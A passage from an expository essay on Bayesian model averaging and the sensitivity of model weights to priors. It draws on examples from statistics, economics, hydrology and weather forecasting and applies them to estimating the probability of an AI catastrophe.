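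Lovric disputes Kass and Raftery's description of the Bayes factor as a summary of the evidence the data provide. In one of his examples, a clinical trial with 5,000 patients gives a result exactly at the 5% level. The Bayes factor in favor of no effect ranges from 0.62 to 20.7 as the prior standard deviation goes from 0.05 to 2. With equal prior weights, M0's posterior weight would be 38% in the first case and 95% in the second. Lovric considers all of these priors defensible. A medical researcher with some knowledge of the treatment could narrow the range by ruling out several of them, but the weights would then depend on knowledge that is not in the trial data.

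Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, dismiss the philosophical debate and ask what happens if M0's prior weight depends on t. If the prior weight stays fixed while t grows without bound, the posterior favours M0 whatever the data. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, M0's posterior weight can settle at a sensible value, but in the limit a prior weight of zero would become a positive posterior weight, which is incoherent. If it shrinks faster still, the posterior favours M1 whatever the data. They conclude that t must be finite.

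Their analysis also shows that nobody can judge a prior weight without knowing the models' parameter priors. In the thermometer case with t = 100, the engineer would have to give M0 a prior weight of about 1% to keep its posterior weight at 31%. An engineer who uses equal prior weights with t = 100 therefore strongly favors M0, even though equal weights sound neutral.

Wagenmakers and Ly show that the same conflict appears whenever one model's prior is more concentrated around zero than the other's. It does not depend on M0's unrealistic assumption that the thermometer's bias is exactly zero. If M0 instead allowed a small bias, with a prior standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, its weight at t = 100 would still be 98%. So the problem extends to rival models of AI risk, even though hardly any of them would fix a risk at exactly zero.

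### The care that parameter priors need

The statistician Radford Neal warns that with a fairly large amount of data, the exact prior for a parameter often makes little difference to conclusions within a model, and analysts get used to choosing priors casually. But the same priors are crucial to the model probabilities used in averaging. An overly vague prior puts probability on values that fit the data badly and that the analyst may never have found plausible, which lowers the model's probability.

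Neal adds that the priors for every model must be chosen with equal care, and he doubts that anyone can ensure this. A researcher who thinks hard about the priors for a favorite model and quickly writes down wide ones for its rivals gives the favorite an advantage that will look like evidence. Neal thinks even equal effort is not enough, because each prior must express what the researcher actually knows. He suspects this may be beyond human ability for models with many parameters.

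Suppose two copies of one model both leave the thermometer's bias free, but the first gives it a uniform prior from −1 to 1 degree and the second a uniform prior from −10 to 10. After the hundred readings, both copies put almost all their posterior probability between 0 and 0.5 degrees, and their forecasts for the next reading are practically identical. But the second copy gave that region a tenth as much prior probability, so the Bayes factor is 10 in favor of the first, and equal prior weights become posterior weights of 91% and 9%.

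Averaging only these two copies does no harm, because they make the same forecasts. The choice of copy matters when the set includes a different model. With equal prior weights, M0 gets a posterior weight of 26% against the narrow copy and 78% against the wide one. An author who used only one copy might never realize how much the result depended on that choice.

Lawrence, Gramacy and colleagues (2018) encountered the problem when analyzing counts of North American ducks in *The Importance of Prior Choice in Model Selection*. They wanted to know whether crowding in earlier years slows a population's growth, and how many years back the effect reaches. They compared six models, ranging from no effect to an effect that reaches back five years, with one coefficient added for each additional year.

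Giving every coefficient the same independent normal prior is convenient, but whether a population explodes or swings wildly depends mainly on the sum of the coefficients, and the sum of five such coefficients is more uncertain than any one of them. With a variance of 1 for each coefficient, the one-year model had a 48% prior chance of a sum in the plausible range, while the five-year model had only 31%. The longer model therefore started at a disadvantage, even though Lawrence and colleagues had given all six models equal prior weights. In their simulations, the model probabilities under such priors were far from equal after a single usable observation.

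Real counts could not quickly correct the bias toward simple models, because only about fifty years of them existed. Even when Lawrence and colleagues simulated the data from a known model, a record of that length would give the right model a probability of perhaps 60%. They recommend priors that give the sum the same spread in every model and exclude populations that nobody would expect in nature. They report that this reduced the bias and improved the averaged forecasts.

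Making a prior very diffuse and calling it uninformative does not avoid such judgments. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, calls this procedure standard but questionable. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, point out that a diffuse prior can be nearly neutral for estimating a parameter but highly informative for choosing a model. An improper prior, such as a uniform one over an infinite range, is worse, because the marginal likelihood then contains an arbitrary constant. Statisticians have proposed standard priors as a remedy, but these also require some way of setting the width.

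### When the width of the prior does not matter

In all of these cases, the data bear on the free parameter. If the data are equally probable under every value of the parameter, the likelihood is flat, and the width of the prior has no effect on the model's weight.

Llorente and colleagues explain this by noting that a marginal likelihood is an average of the probabilities the model assigns to the data at different parameter values, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. If those probabilities are all equal, the marginal likelihood has that same value under any proper prior, however wide.

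An invented example about AI shows the difference. In it, systems cannot cause a catastrophe until they pass some level of capability, and each deployment above that level has the same independent chance of causing one. Model F fixes this chance at 1%. Model V treats it as unknown and gives it a uniform prior, either from 0 to 100% or from 0 to 10%. The two models have equal prior weights.

Until someone deploys such a system, the likelihood is flat and each model keeps its weight of 50%. But the estimated risk from the first deployment under V is the mean of V's prior, which is 50% with the wide prior and 5% with the narrow one.

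Then suppose that 20 deployments pass without a catastrophe. Under model F, the probability of this is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Under V, it is 1/21, or 4.8%, with the wide prior and 42% with the narrow one. The wide-prior figure is low because that prior puts much of its weight on risks so high that a catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by then.

| | V's prior from 0 to 100% | V's prior from 0 to 10% |
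|---|---|---|
| V's weight before any deployment | 50% | 50% |
| V's own estimate of the risk | 50% | 5% |
| Averaged estimate | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| V's weight after 20 safe deployments | 5.5% | 34% |
| V's own estimate of the risk | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Averaged estimate | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Before any deployment, the wide prior makes the average more than eight times as high as the narrow prior does, but after 20 safe deployments it makes the average lower. V's estimate is still higher with the wide prior, but V has lost so much weight that its estimate barely affects the average. A vague prior is therefore neither cautious nor alarmist in general, because whether it raises or lowers the average depends on how much relevant data there is.

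V deserves to lose so much weight for its wide prior if the author believed what that prior implies. A uniform prior from 0 to 100% gives even odds of a catastrophe on the first deployment, and that forecast failed. If the author only meant "I have no idea", the loss of weight reflects a poor translation of that ignorance into a prior.

The choice of t affects a model's own forecasts most when data are scarce. Before the engineer takes any readings, the chance under M1 that the first difference will exceed 3 degrees is 1.7% if t = 1 and 49% if t = 100. After the hundred readings, the chance for the next difference is 0.3% in both cases.

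Models of AI risk are also likely to have some parameters that the data bear on and others that they don't. Suppose two more models, X and Y, have equal prior weights. Each contains a yearly chance of a serious AI accident today and a separate chance of catastrophe once systems pass the dangerous level. X fixes the accident rate at exactly 1% and gives the chance of catastrophe a uniform prior from 0 to 100%, to represent complete ignorance. Y gives the accident rate the uniform prior and fixes the chance of catastrophe at exactly 1%. Before any data are observed, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 50% under X and 1% under Y, so the average is 25.5%.

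Ten years without an accident have a probability of 90% under X and 9% under Y, so X's weight rises to 91%. This raises the average risk of catastrophe from 25.5% to 45.5%, though neither author thought that accidents today carried any information about the later risk. X gains weight because its forecast about accidents was precise and accurate, but that weight also applies to its vague guess about catastrophe, which no observation has tested.

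## The view that the average only restates the modeler's opinion

When the Bayes factors are close to 1, the average is little more than the models' probabilities combined using weights the analyst chose. For AI catastrophe, most of those probabilities also come from someone's judgment. A skeptic can therefore say that the average only restates people's judgments, and that the formula makes an opinion look like a finding.

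### Any figure between the lowest and the highest

A weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component or rise above its highest. The three invented models of AI catastrophe, at 1%, 10% and 50%, can therefore only give averages from 1% to 50%, but within that range the analyst can get any figure at all. If Model B gets no weight, an average of F percent requires a weight on Model C of

(F − 1) / 49

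An average risk of 2% requires a weight of 2% on the higher-risk model, an average of 10% requires 18%, and an average of 25% requires 49%. An analyst who already believes that the risk is about 10% can work backward to the weights that produce it.

Even with evidence, an analyst can choose prior weights that produce a desired average, unless they commit to the weights before seeing the evidence. Suppose some evidence is twice as likely under model C as under model A, and the analyst still wants to report an average of 10%. They can give C a prior weight of 10% instead of 18%, and the evidence will raise it to 18%. Someone who sees only the final average cannot tell that the prior weight was adjusted.

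The average can also convey less than the analyst's opinion, because different opinions can produce the same average. An average of 10% could come from complete confidence in B, or from a weight of 82% on A and 18% on C. The first analyst thinks the risk is moderate, while the second thinks it is probably tiny but may be enormous, and should be willing to pay a lot for research that could distinguish A from C.

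The limits of 1% and 50% also depend on which models the analyst lists. Without C, the average cannot exceed 10%, whatever the weights. Adding a fourth model at 90% raises the equal-weight average from 20.3% to 37.75%.

### How many models there are

Equal weights seem to keep the analyst's opinion out, but they depend on how the analyst counts the models. Suppose someone divides Model C into two variants, one in which people lose control of AI suddenly and one in which they lose it gradually, and each variant still gives a 50% chance of catastrophe. Equal weights on all four models now give

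(1 + 10 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 27.75%

Dividing C in two doubles its odds against A and B, as evidence twice as likely under C did in the earlier example, so the average is the same even though nobody has observed anything here. Dividing A in two instead would lower the average to 15.5%. The average would be 42.6% with ten variants of C and 5.8% with ten variants of A.

Researchers who take an account seriously tend to produce many versions of it, so giving each version equal weight may partly measure how much attention each account has received, even when no one intends to mislead.

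Statisticians have the same problem with regressions. An analyst with p possible explanatory variables can include or leave out each one, which makes 2ᵖ models. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers a case where one variable is unrelated to the others and the rest are nearly identical copies of each other. The analyst effectively has four choices, however many copies there are: use neither kind of variable, only the distinct one, only copies, or both. George thinks each choice should get a probability of 1/4. With ten variables, nine of them copies, equal weights on all 1,024 models give the model with only the distinct variable a probability of about 0.1%. Each further copy halves that probability, even if the distinct variable is the only one that matters.

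His remedy is a dilution prior, which spreads probability evenly over neighborhoods of similar models and then divides each neighborhood's share among its members. He outlines three ways to build one:

- Generate random imaginary data many times and count how often each model comes closest to them. Similar models split the wins.
- Reduce a regression's weight when its variables are highly correlated with each other.
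- Weight each model by the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each, but if two of them move together until they coincide, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The third method would help with the divided Model C, but the analyst still has to decide what "distance" means. One of George's suggestions is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to possible data. By that measure, if A, B and C made the same predictions about all observable data, every distance between them would be zero and the method would give no weights.

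The analyst could instead measure distance by the models' probabilities of catastrophe. Using plain differences (9 points between A and B, 40 between B and C, 49 between A and C) gives weights of about 30%, 25% and 45%, and an average of 25.5%. Using ratios, by taking logarithms, gives 20.5%. Under plain differences, dividing C into two variants raises the average only to 26.5%, so dilution removes most of the effect of the split. But choosing differences over ratios raises the average by five points, and no data about AI bear on that choice.

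*On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging* (Ley and Steel, 2008) mentions another approach, which is to divide the prior weight first among broad theories and then among the versions of each. This stops a theory from gaining weight by having many versions, but someone has to decide what counts as one theory. An analyst who regards A and B as two versions of the theory that people stay in control would give that theory half the weight and C the other half. The average would again be 27.75%, this time without splitting C.

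George himself does not recommend dilution for comparing just two models, because their relative strength should not depend on whether the analyst is also considering a third.

### Growth regressions

Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have many possible explanations and few countries to test them on. Ley and Steel analyzed three published data sets, with 41 to 67 explanatory variables and 72 to 93 countries, under eight combinations of common prior assumptions. They varied the width of the parameter priors, the number of variables the analyst expected to matter (7 or half the total), and whether each variable's chance of entering the equation was fixed in advance or itself uncertain.

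In the data set with 41 variables and 72 countries, the posterior mean number of variables in the equation ranged from 5.7 to 19.8. For some of these variables, the table gives the posterior probability that each belongs in the equation, under two analyses that differ only in how many variables the analyst expected the equation to contain.

| Variable | Analyst expects 7 variables | Analyst expects 20.5 variables |
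|---|---|---|
| Hindu share of the population | 6% | 97% |
| Size of the labor force | 4% | 95% |
| Enrollment in higher education | 2% | 91% |
| Years with an open economy | 56% | 7% |
| Confucian share of the population | 99% | 100% |
| Equipment investment | 95% | 97% |

The answer to whether higher education promotes growth mainly reflects what the analyst assumed. But the last two rows hardly change, and five of the 41 variables had a probability of at least 50% under all eight combinations. The skeptic's claim is therefore too strong in this case, because the data did settle something.

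Two earlier teams had used different priors and reached similar conclusions from these data, which made the conclusions look robust. Ley and Steel call the agreement a fluke, and their formulas for the largest set of variables show why it occurred. When two equations fit equally well and one had an extra variable, the first team's parameter priors in effect divided the larger equation's odds by about 9, and its prior weights divided them by about 9 again, for a total penalty of about 80. The second team's parameter priors divided the odds by 67, and its prior weights were neutral. The teams agreed because their combined assumptions happened to penalize larger equations by similar amounts. If they had exchanged prior weights, the penalties would have been about 9 and 570.

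The forecasts depended on the priors much less. Ley and Steel split each data set at random 100 times, fitted the models to 85% of the countries and scored the averaged forecasts on the rest. Lower scores are better. On the 41-variable data, the mean score ranged from 1.58 to 1.65 across the eight combinations, compared with 2.05 for an equation with no explanatory variables. On the 67-variable data, seven of the combinations scored between 1.74 and 1.81, but the eighth scored 2.18, worse than the 2.08 for the same equation with no variables.

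The forecasts are probably so stable because many growth variables are correlated, which means different equations can give similar forecasts. Models A, B and C have no such agreement, because they differ in the probability that the analyst wants to average.

### Fractured rock and groundwater

Hydrologists have studied the effect of prior weights separately from that of parameter priors. In *Sensitivity analysis and assessment of prior model probabilities in MLBMA*, Ye, Neuman and colleagues (2005) used seven models of how easily air passes through fractured tuff, a volcanic rock. Each model has a different formula for how two measurements become less alike the farther apart they are taken. Ye and colleagues examined how sensitive the averaged predictions were to the seven prior weights, then looked for a better way to set the weights.

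In their method, an analyst or group first states how plausible the models are relative to each other. The method then finds the most even weights that fit the statement, by maximizing their entropy. If different analysts make different statements, the data help choose among the resulting sets of weights. For the three models of AI catastrophe, an analyst might say only that A is at least twice as plausible as either B or C. The most even weights that satisfy this are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which give an average of 15.5%. An analyst who said the same of C would get 27.75%.

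On the rock data, the weights from this method left less uncertainty and gave better predictions than equal weights. They also did better than informed weights that violated the usual preference for simpler models. The average did contain the analysts' opinions, and it was more accurate because of them.

The researchers could find this out because they had measurements to check predictions against. Ye, Neuman and Meyer had earlier used the same data and models in *Maximum Likelihood Bayesian Averaging of Spatial Variability Models in Unsaturated Fractured Tuff* (2004). They left out one borehole at a time and found that an average of four models predicted better than any single one. An analyst of AI catastrophe has no comparable measurements, and so cannot use this test to tell an informed opinion about the weights from an uninformed one.

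Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis of prior model probabilities and the value of prior knowledge*, tried many combinations of prior weights on seven models of a hypothetical groundwater system. They found the averaged predictions "very sensitive" to the weights. Including prior knowledge about the models reduced the variance of the predictions by up to 60% compared with having none, which they count as better performance. But a smaller variance is not always an improvement, because putting all the weight on one model removes all disagreement between models even if that model is wrong. Rojas and colleagues recommend combining prior knowledge with more data, because the share of the variance from disagreement between models did not fall much.

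### Probabilities without a reference class or a theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object both to the numbers that go into such an average and to how people combine them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to skeptics.

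One possible justification is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider AI extinction far more unusual than even the collapse of the USSR.

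A tested theory could substitute for past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and nuclear test data help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of the system.

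That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In a tournament on existential risk in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the forecasting experts gave 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that there was little evidence to persuade anyone and that the forecasts mostly reflected the beliefs people started with. If so, priors dominated these forecasts, as they dominate a model average when evidence cannot separate the models.

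A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimates of small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under their assumptions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. Their example concerns overestimates, and they note that the same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens.

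Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these particular estimates in public policy. They do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, and they allow that better evidence could change the situation.

Supporters of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, but in words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. Numbers also make inconsistency easier to catch. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major cyberattack at 1%, then says that the attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a risk of at least one in 100,000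 today.

Forecasters' probabilities can also be checked against outcomes, at least on questions that are eventually settled. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% on December 15, 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, and the invasion began on February 24. This answers the claim that stated probabilities are useless, but it does not make an estimate of extinction accurate, because a person can state a number clearly and revise it consistently after starting from a guess.

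### Which complaints are about averaging

The missing reference class and theory and the uninformative track records would also be problems for an analyst who announced a risk of 10% without averaging any models, or who trusted Model C alone. Perfect weights on A, B and C would not remove them, because the problems concern where the 1%, 10% and 50% came from.

Averaging does make the result sensitive to the prior weights and to how the analyst divides and lists the models, even when data are plentiful, as the growth regressions show. An average can also hide disagreement among the models. An analyst can reduce these problems by publishing the models, their probabilities and the weights, so that readers can divide the models differently or substitute their own weights.

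Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that possibility has to guess. This applies whether the forecaster relies on a single model of AI catastrophe or averages several, but only averaging requires the forecaster to write the guess down as a prior weight.

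## The view that averaging helps even with subjective weights

A defender of averaging can admit that the weights are opinions, perhaps even arbitrary, and still prefer averaging to picking the model that seems most plausible and ignoring the rest, as people often do.

### Consistency with one's own beliefs

Suppose an analyst believes that exactly one of the models A, B and C is true, gives them weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and accepts their probabilities of catastrophe (1%, 10% and 50%). The averaging formula is then the law of total probability, which applies whenever exactly one of a set of possibilities is true, so the analyst is already committed to the weighted average, a 4.8% probability of catastrophe.

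An analyst who announces 1% instead, because A is the most plausible model, can be led into a certain loss. Suppose someone offers the analyst three tickets, one for each model, that each pay $100 if a catastrophe happens and that model is true. By the analyst's own beliefs the tickets are worth $0.80, $1.50 and $2.50, so the analyst buys all three for $4.80. The same person then buys from the analyst, for the $1 that the announced 1% implies, a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens under any model. If there is no catastrophe, no ticket pays. If there is one, the analyst collects $100 and owes $100. The analyst loses $3.80 either way, so the bets can be settled without finding out which model was true.

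Hoeting and colleagues call averaging a "coherent mechanism" for handling model uncertainty. Coherence in this sense means only that a person's beliefs fit together. The analyst who reverses the weights and gets 41.6% is just as coherent. Someone who finds 4.8% absurd can also remain coherent by changing a weight or a model's probability instead of accepting the result.

The argument also requires a complete list of models. If the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that all three are wrong, the three together contribute only 3.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The total could be anything from 3.8% to 23.8%, depending on how likely a catastrophe would be if all three are wrong, which none of them can estimate.

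### Insurance against a bad pick

Forecasters often score a probability by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes it as a measure of how badly a forecast did, so lower is better. With equal weights, the three models and their average score as follows:

| Forecast | Loss if a catastrophe happens | Loss if none happens |
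|---|---|---|
| Model A (1%) | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| Model B (10%) | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| Model C (50%) | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| Mean of the three losses | 2.53 | 0.270 |
| The average (20.3%) | 1.59 | 0.227 |

The average has a lower loss than the mean of the models' losses in both columns. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If pₖ is the probability that model k gave to what happened, and wₖ is its weight, then

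−ln(Σₖ wₖpₖ) ≤ Σₖ wₖ(−ln pₖ)

Averaging can help even with subjective weights because, when an event happens, lowering its forecast probability increases log loss much more than raising it by the same amount reduces the loss. For example, forecasting 1% instead of 10% adds 2.30 to the loss, while forecasting 19% instead of 10% subtracts only 0.64.

Since the inequality holds for any weights, even random ones, it can't help anyone choose them. If a catastrophe happens, the first analyst's average has a loss of 3.04, compared with 4.06 for the weighted mean of the models' losses. For the analyst with the reversed weights, the figures are 0.88 and 1.13. Both analysts get the guaranteed improvement, but their losses still differ widely.

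The weighted mean is also an odd benchmark, because it is the expected loss of someone who picks one model at random, using the weights as probabilities. Averaging protects that person from picking a bad model. But someone who would have used Model A anyway does better without averaging if no catastrophe happens, with a loss of 0.010 instead of 0.227. For a single yes-or-no event, at least one model always does at least as well as the average, because the average can't lie outside the range of the models' probabilities.

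The average gives the outcome a probability of at least wₖpₖ, where wₖ is model k's weight and pₖ is the probability model k gave, so its logarithmic loss can exceed model k's by at most ln(1/wₖ). That is 1.10 for a model with a weight of one third and 3.00 for a model with a weight of 5%. If the analyst makes many forecasts and updates the weights by Bayes's theorem after each outcome, the same limit applies to the total loss over the whole series. Over 1,000 forecasts, an average that began with only 5% on the best model would lose at most 0.003 more per forecast than that model did. This protects someone who forecasts every day very well, but with a one-time catastrophe, the whole extra loss may fall on a single forecast.

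*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a 1994 paper by Madigan and Raftery for the claim that Bayesian model averaging predicts at least as well as any single model by log score. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that this result relies on the strong assumption that outcomes follow the averaged distribution exactly. If the true chance of catastrophe is 20.3%, the equal-weight average has the lowest expected loss, 0.505, followed by Model B at 0.552. If the true chance is 1%, the average's expected loss is 0.241, compared with 0.127 for B and 0.056 for A. The result therefore shows that analysts should expect their own average to score best, because it represents what they believe.

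Other guarantees have a similar condition. The economics review reports that averaging minimizes expected squared error if the set of models includes the one that generated the data. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, finds that averaging is never worse than stacking when the correct model is in the set.

Even with plenty of data, the gain can be small. Hoeting and colleagues used data on patients with a liver disease to compare averaging with two ways of picking a single model. Of the patients that averaging classed as high risk, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two methods. In a published comment on the paper, the statistician David Draper calculated standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points for these rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory." He suspected that averaging over many random splits of the data would show a difference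 that was statistically significant but not large in practical terms.

### Small weights on severe models

A more specific reason not to pick one model applies to catastrophes, where a model with little weight can contribute much of the risk. Model C has a weight of only 5% but contributes 2.5 of the first analyst's 4.8 percentage points, so if that analyst planned around Model A alone, they would leave out most of the risk they believe in.

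Reassuring models have no comparable effect. If the analyst moved five points of weight from A to a model in which catastrophe is impossible, the average would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, because A's estimate is already close to zero. The average can therefore be several times the estimate from the model the analyst thinks is probably right, and this doesn't indicate a mistake.

However, small weights are the hardest to judge. If the analyst offsets any change in C's weight by changing A's, the average is 2.8% when C has a weight of 1% and 7.3% when it has a weight of 10%. Few people could say confidently whether they give a theory of AI development 1%, 5% or 10%, though it may be easier to judge whether the weight is high enough to make some precaution worth taking. The arithmetic is also easy to abuse. A new model in which catastrophe is certain raises the average by nearly as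 many percentage points as the weight it gets, so an extreme theory given a few percent out of politeness can add more to the average than all the other models combined.

### Weights on paper

Analysts who write their weights down can find out where they disagree, which they could not do if they had only said "low" and "high". The two opposed analysts are about 37 points apart, at 4.8% and 41.6%. If both learned that Model C was false, the first would fall to 2.4% and the second to 7.8%, about 5 points apart. If they learned that C was true, both would be at 50%. Learning that B was false would leave them 43 points apart. Their dispute is therefore almost entirely about C, and they should look for evidence that bears on it before they argue about A and B.

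This seems the most useful of the four arguments, but it supports publishing the models and their weights more than averaging the models, since readers who have both can calculate the average themselves.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that building a model of AI risk is valuable even before anyone has put numbers into it, because the work clarifies assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence. The paper describes a system that would record the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modelers are. When new information arrived, the model's maintainers could see which assumptions it undermined. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a new capability evaluation would each be a reason to revise the model, even if no update was scheduled.

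### The case for several models of AI risk

The paper by Jackson and colleagues came out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and AI governance. It focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI, through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. So it doesn't estimate the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, but many of the same problems arise.

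The experts were coming to agree that the field should expect to need several models, partly because people ask different questions. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about the threshold, while someone choosing between safety measures needs one that represents the causes accurately. A single model built for both purposes might distort the answers.

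The other reason is uncertainty about how to model the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that keeping several models with slightly different assumptions, and comparing their results, "may be the most principled and defensible path forward." They would average the results statistically. As a precedent, they cite weather forecasting, where they say Bayesian model averaging has produced calibrated forecasts and narrower prediction intervals than the raw forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, their 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. Yet they do not say where the weights for AI risk models should come from, and they list methods for combining the models' outputs among the problems that still need research.

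### How forecasters trained the weather weights

The precedent is *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005), which studied 48-hour temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. The University of Washington ran the same weather program five times, starting each run from a different agency's or system's estimate of current conditions. If the five forecasts and the actual temperature had behaved like six draws from one distribution, the temperature would have fallen between the lowest and highest forecasts four times in six (66.7%). It did so only 29% of the time.

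To correct this, Raftery and colleagues used the previous 25 days for which they had both forecasts and measured temperatures. They adjusted each of the five forecasts for its usual error and put a bell curve around each adjusted forecast. They then chose the five weights and the width of the curves to fit the measured temperatures. The 25-day window moved forward with each new forecast, so the weights could change as some forecasts got better or worse.

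In one forecast for the town of Packwood, Washington, the five weights were 0.38, 0.27, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.03. The measured temperature was higher than all five raw forecasts but inside the averaged forecast's 90% interval. Over the whole test, the 90% intervals contained the measured temperature 90.0% of the time.

These intervals were sharper than those from a simple record of past temperatures, averaging 9.6°C wide instead of 28.3°C. But they were not sharper than the raw forecasts, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. The range of the five raw forecasts was 2.5°C wide on average, and the averaged interval meant to contain the same 66.7% of temperatures was 5.3°C wide. The raw forecasts were overconfident, and the method improved them by allowing for more uncertainty.

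Averaging improved the point forecast much less. The average's typical error was 8% smaller than that of the best raw forecast, but only 3% smaller than that of the best forecast after adjustment. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting with statistical calibration in Hungary* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013) similarly reported much better calibration but about the same accuracy for point forecasts.

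Opinion about the five forecasts enters the weights only as a starting guess for the computer's search. The weights also have a different meaning from those in the standard formula, which assumes that one model is true for all the data. Under that assumption, weeks of measurements from many places would tend to push nearly all the weight onto one of the five. Raftery and colleagues instead allowed a different forecast to be best at each place and time, so a weight of 0.38 is the probability that a given forecast is the best one in a particular case. The method's success is good evidence for weights fitted to outcomes, but no evidence for weights that an analyst has made up.

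AI catastrophe has no equivalent of those 25 days. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that even near misses are poorly documented. They suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a challenge and compare the result with the value used in the model.

Such checks could help researchers choose between models of that one step, but the weather study gives a reason not to extend the resulting weights to catastrophe. After adjustment, the forecast that started from the US Navy's data was tied for least accurate of the five on temperature, yet it was nearly as accurate as the best on air pressure. Raftery and colleagues fitted temperature and pressure separately, and their method calls for different weights for each forecasting horizon. If a good record on temperature is such a poor guide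 to accuracy on pressure two days ahead, a good record on hacking exercises may be a very poor guide to whether people will lose control of AI.

### When agreement between models is evidence

Jackson and colleagues also argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions reach similar estimates. This is right if the assumptions really differ. Suppose each of two methods has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a risk is above some level, and a reader starts at even odds. If the methods err independently and both put the risk above that level, the reader should be 84% confident that it is. If they share every source of error, the second method adds nothing, and the reader should be only 70% confident.

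The weather method detected this kind of overlap when it calculated the weights. Three of the five forecasts started from data prepared by the same US agency. One of these was the third most accurate of the five but got a weight of only 0.03, because it was so similar to the other two that it added almost nothing. When Raftery and colleagues left it out, the results barely changed. But they needed the measured temperatures to calculate that weight. Without comparable measurements, people who model AI risk have to look for shared assumptions by reading the models.

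Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their parameters as independent. They consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. An attack with three steps, each with a 20% chance of success, succeeds 0.8% of the time if the steps are independent and 20% of the time if one underlying capability decides all three. Two teams could divide the attack into different steps, both assume independence, and agree closely on a figure that is far too low.

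Models can also leave out the same dangers. The workshop suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, since they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. Averaging these lower bounds gives another lower bound, even if the models agree closely. The paper also raises the possibility of building models from shared components, which would make them easier to compare and save work but would increase the overlap in what they omit.

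Jackson and colleagues think that disagreement between models helps identify which assumptions matter most. This works well when two models differ in one assumption, but if they differ in ten, someone has to change the assumptions one at a time to find the cause. Averaging the two models doesn't help with this.

They add that models may agree on which safety measures work best even when their risk estimates differ widely, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate estimates do. Such agreement would help a government decide what to do first. But if Models A and C both rank the same measure highest and predict that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points under A and 5 points under C. A government deciding whether to accept a large cost for the measure would still need to know how much weight to give each model.

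## The view that rules or predictive records should set the weights

Statisticians have tried to set the weights without relying on the analyst's judgment, either by adopting standard rules for the priors or by scoring the models on how well they predict data. Both approaches need many observed outcomes to work, and they have a good record on problems where those are available.

### Standard widths for parameter priors

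An engineer who can't say how large a thermometer's bias is likely to be can use a prior of standard width instead of one 100 degrees wide. The best-known choice is the unit information prior, which contains about as much information as one typical observation. One reading of the thermometer has a random error of 1 degree, so the prior standard deviation t is also 1 degree. In the earlier example, with 100 readings that averaged 0.25 degrees, this prior gives M0 (the model with no bias) a posterior weight of 31%.

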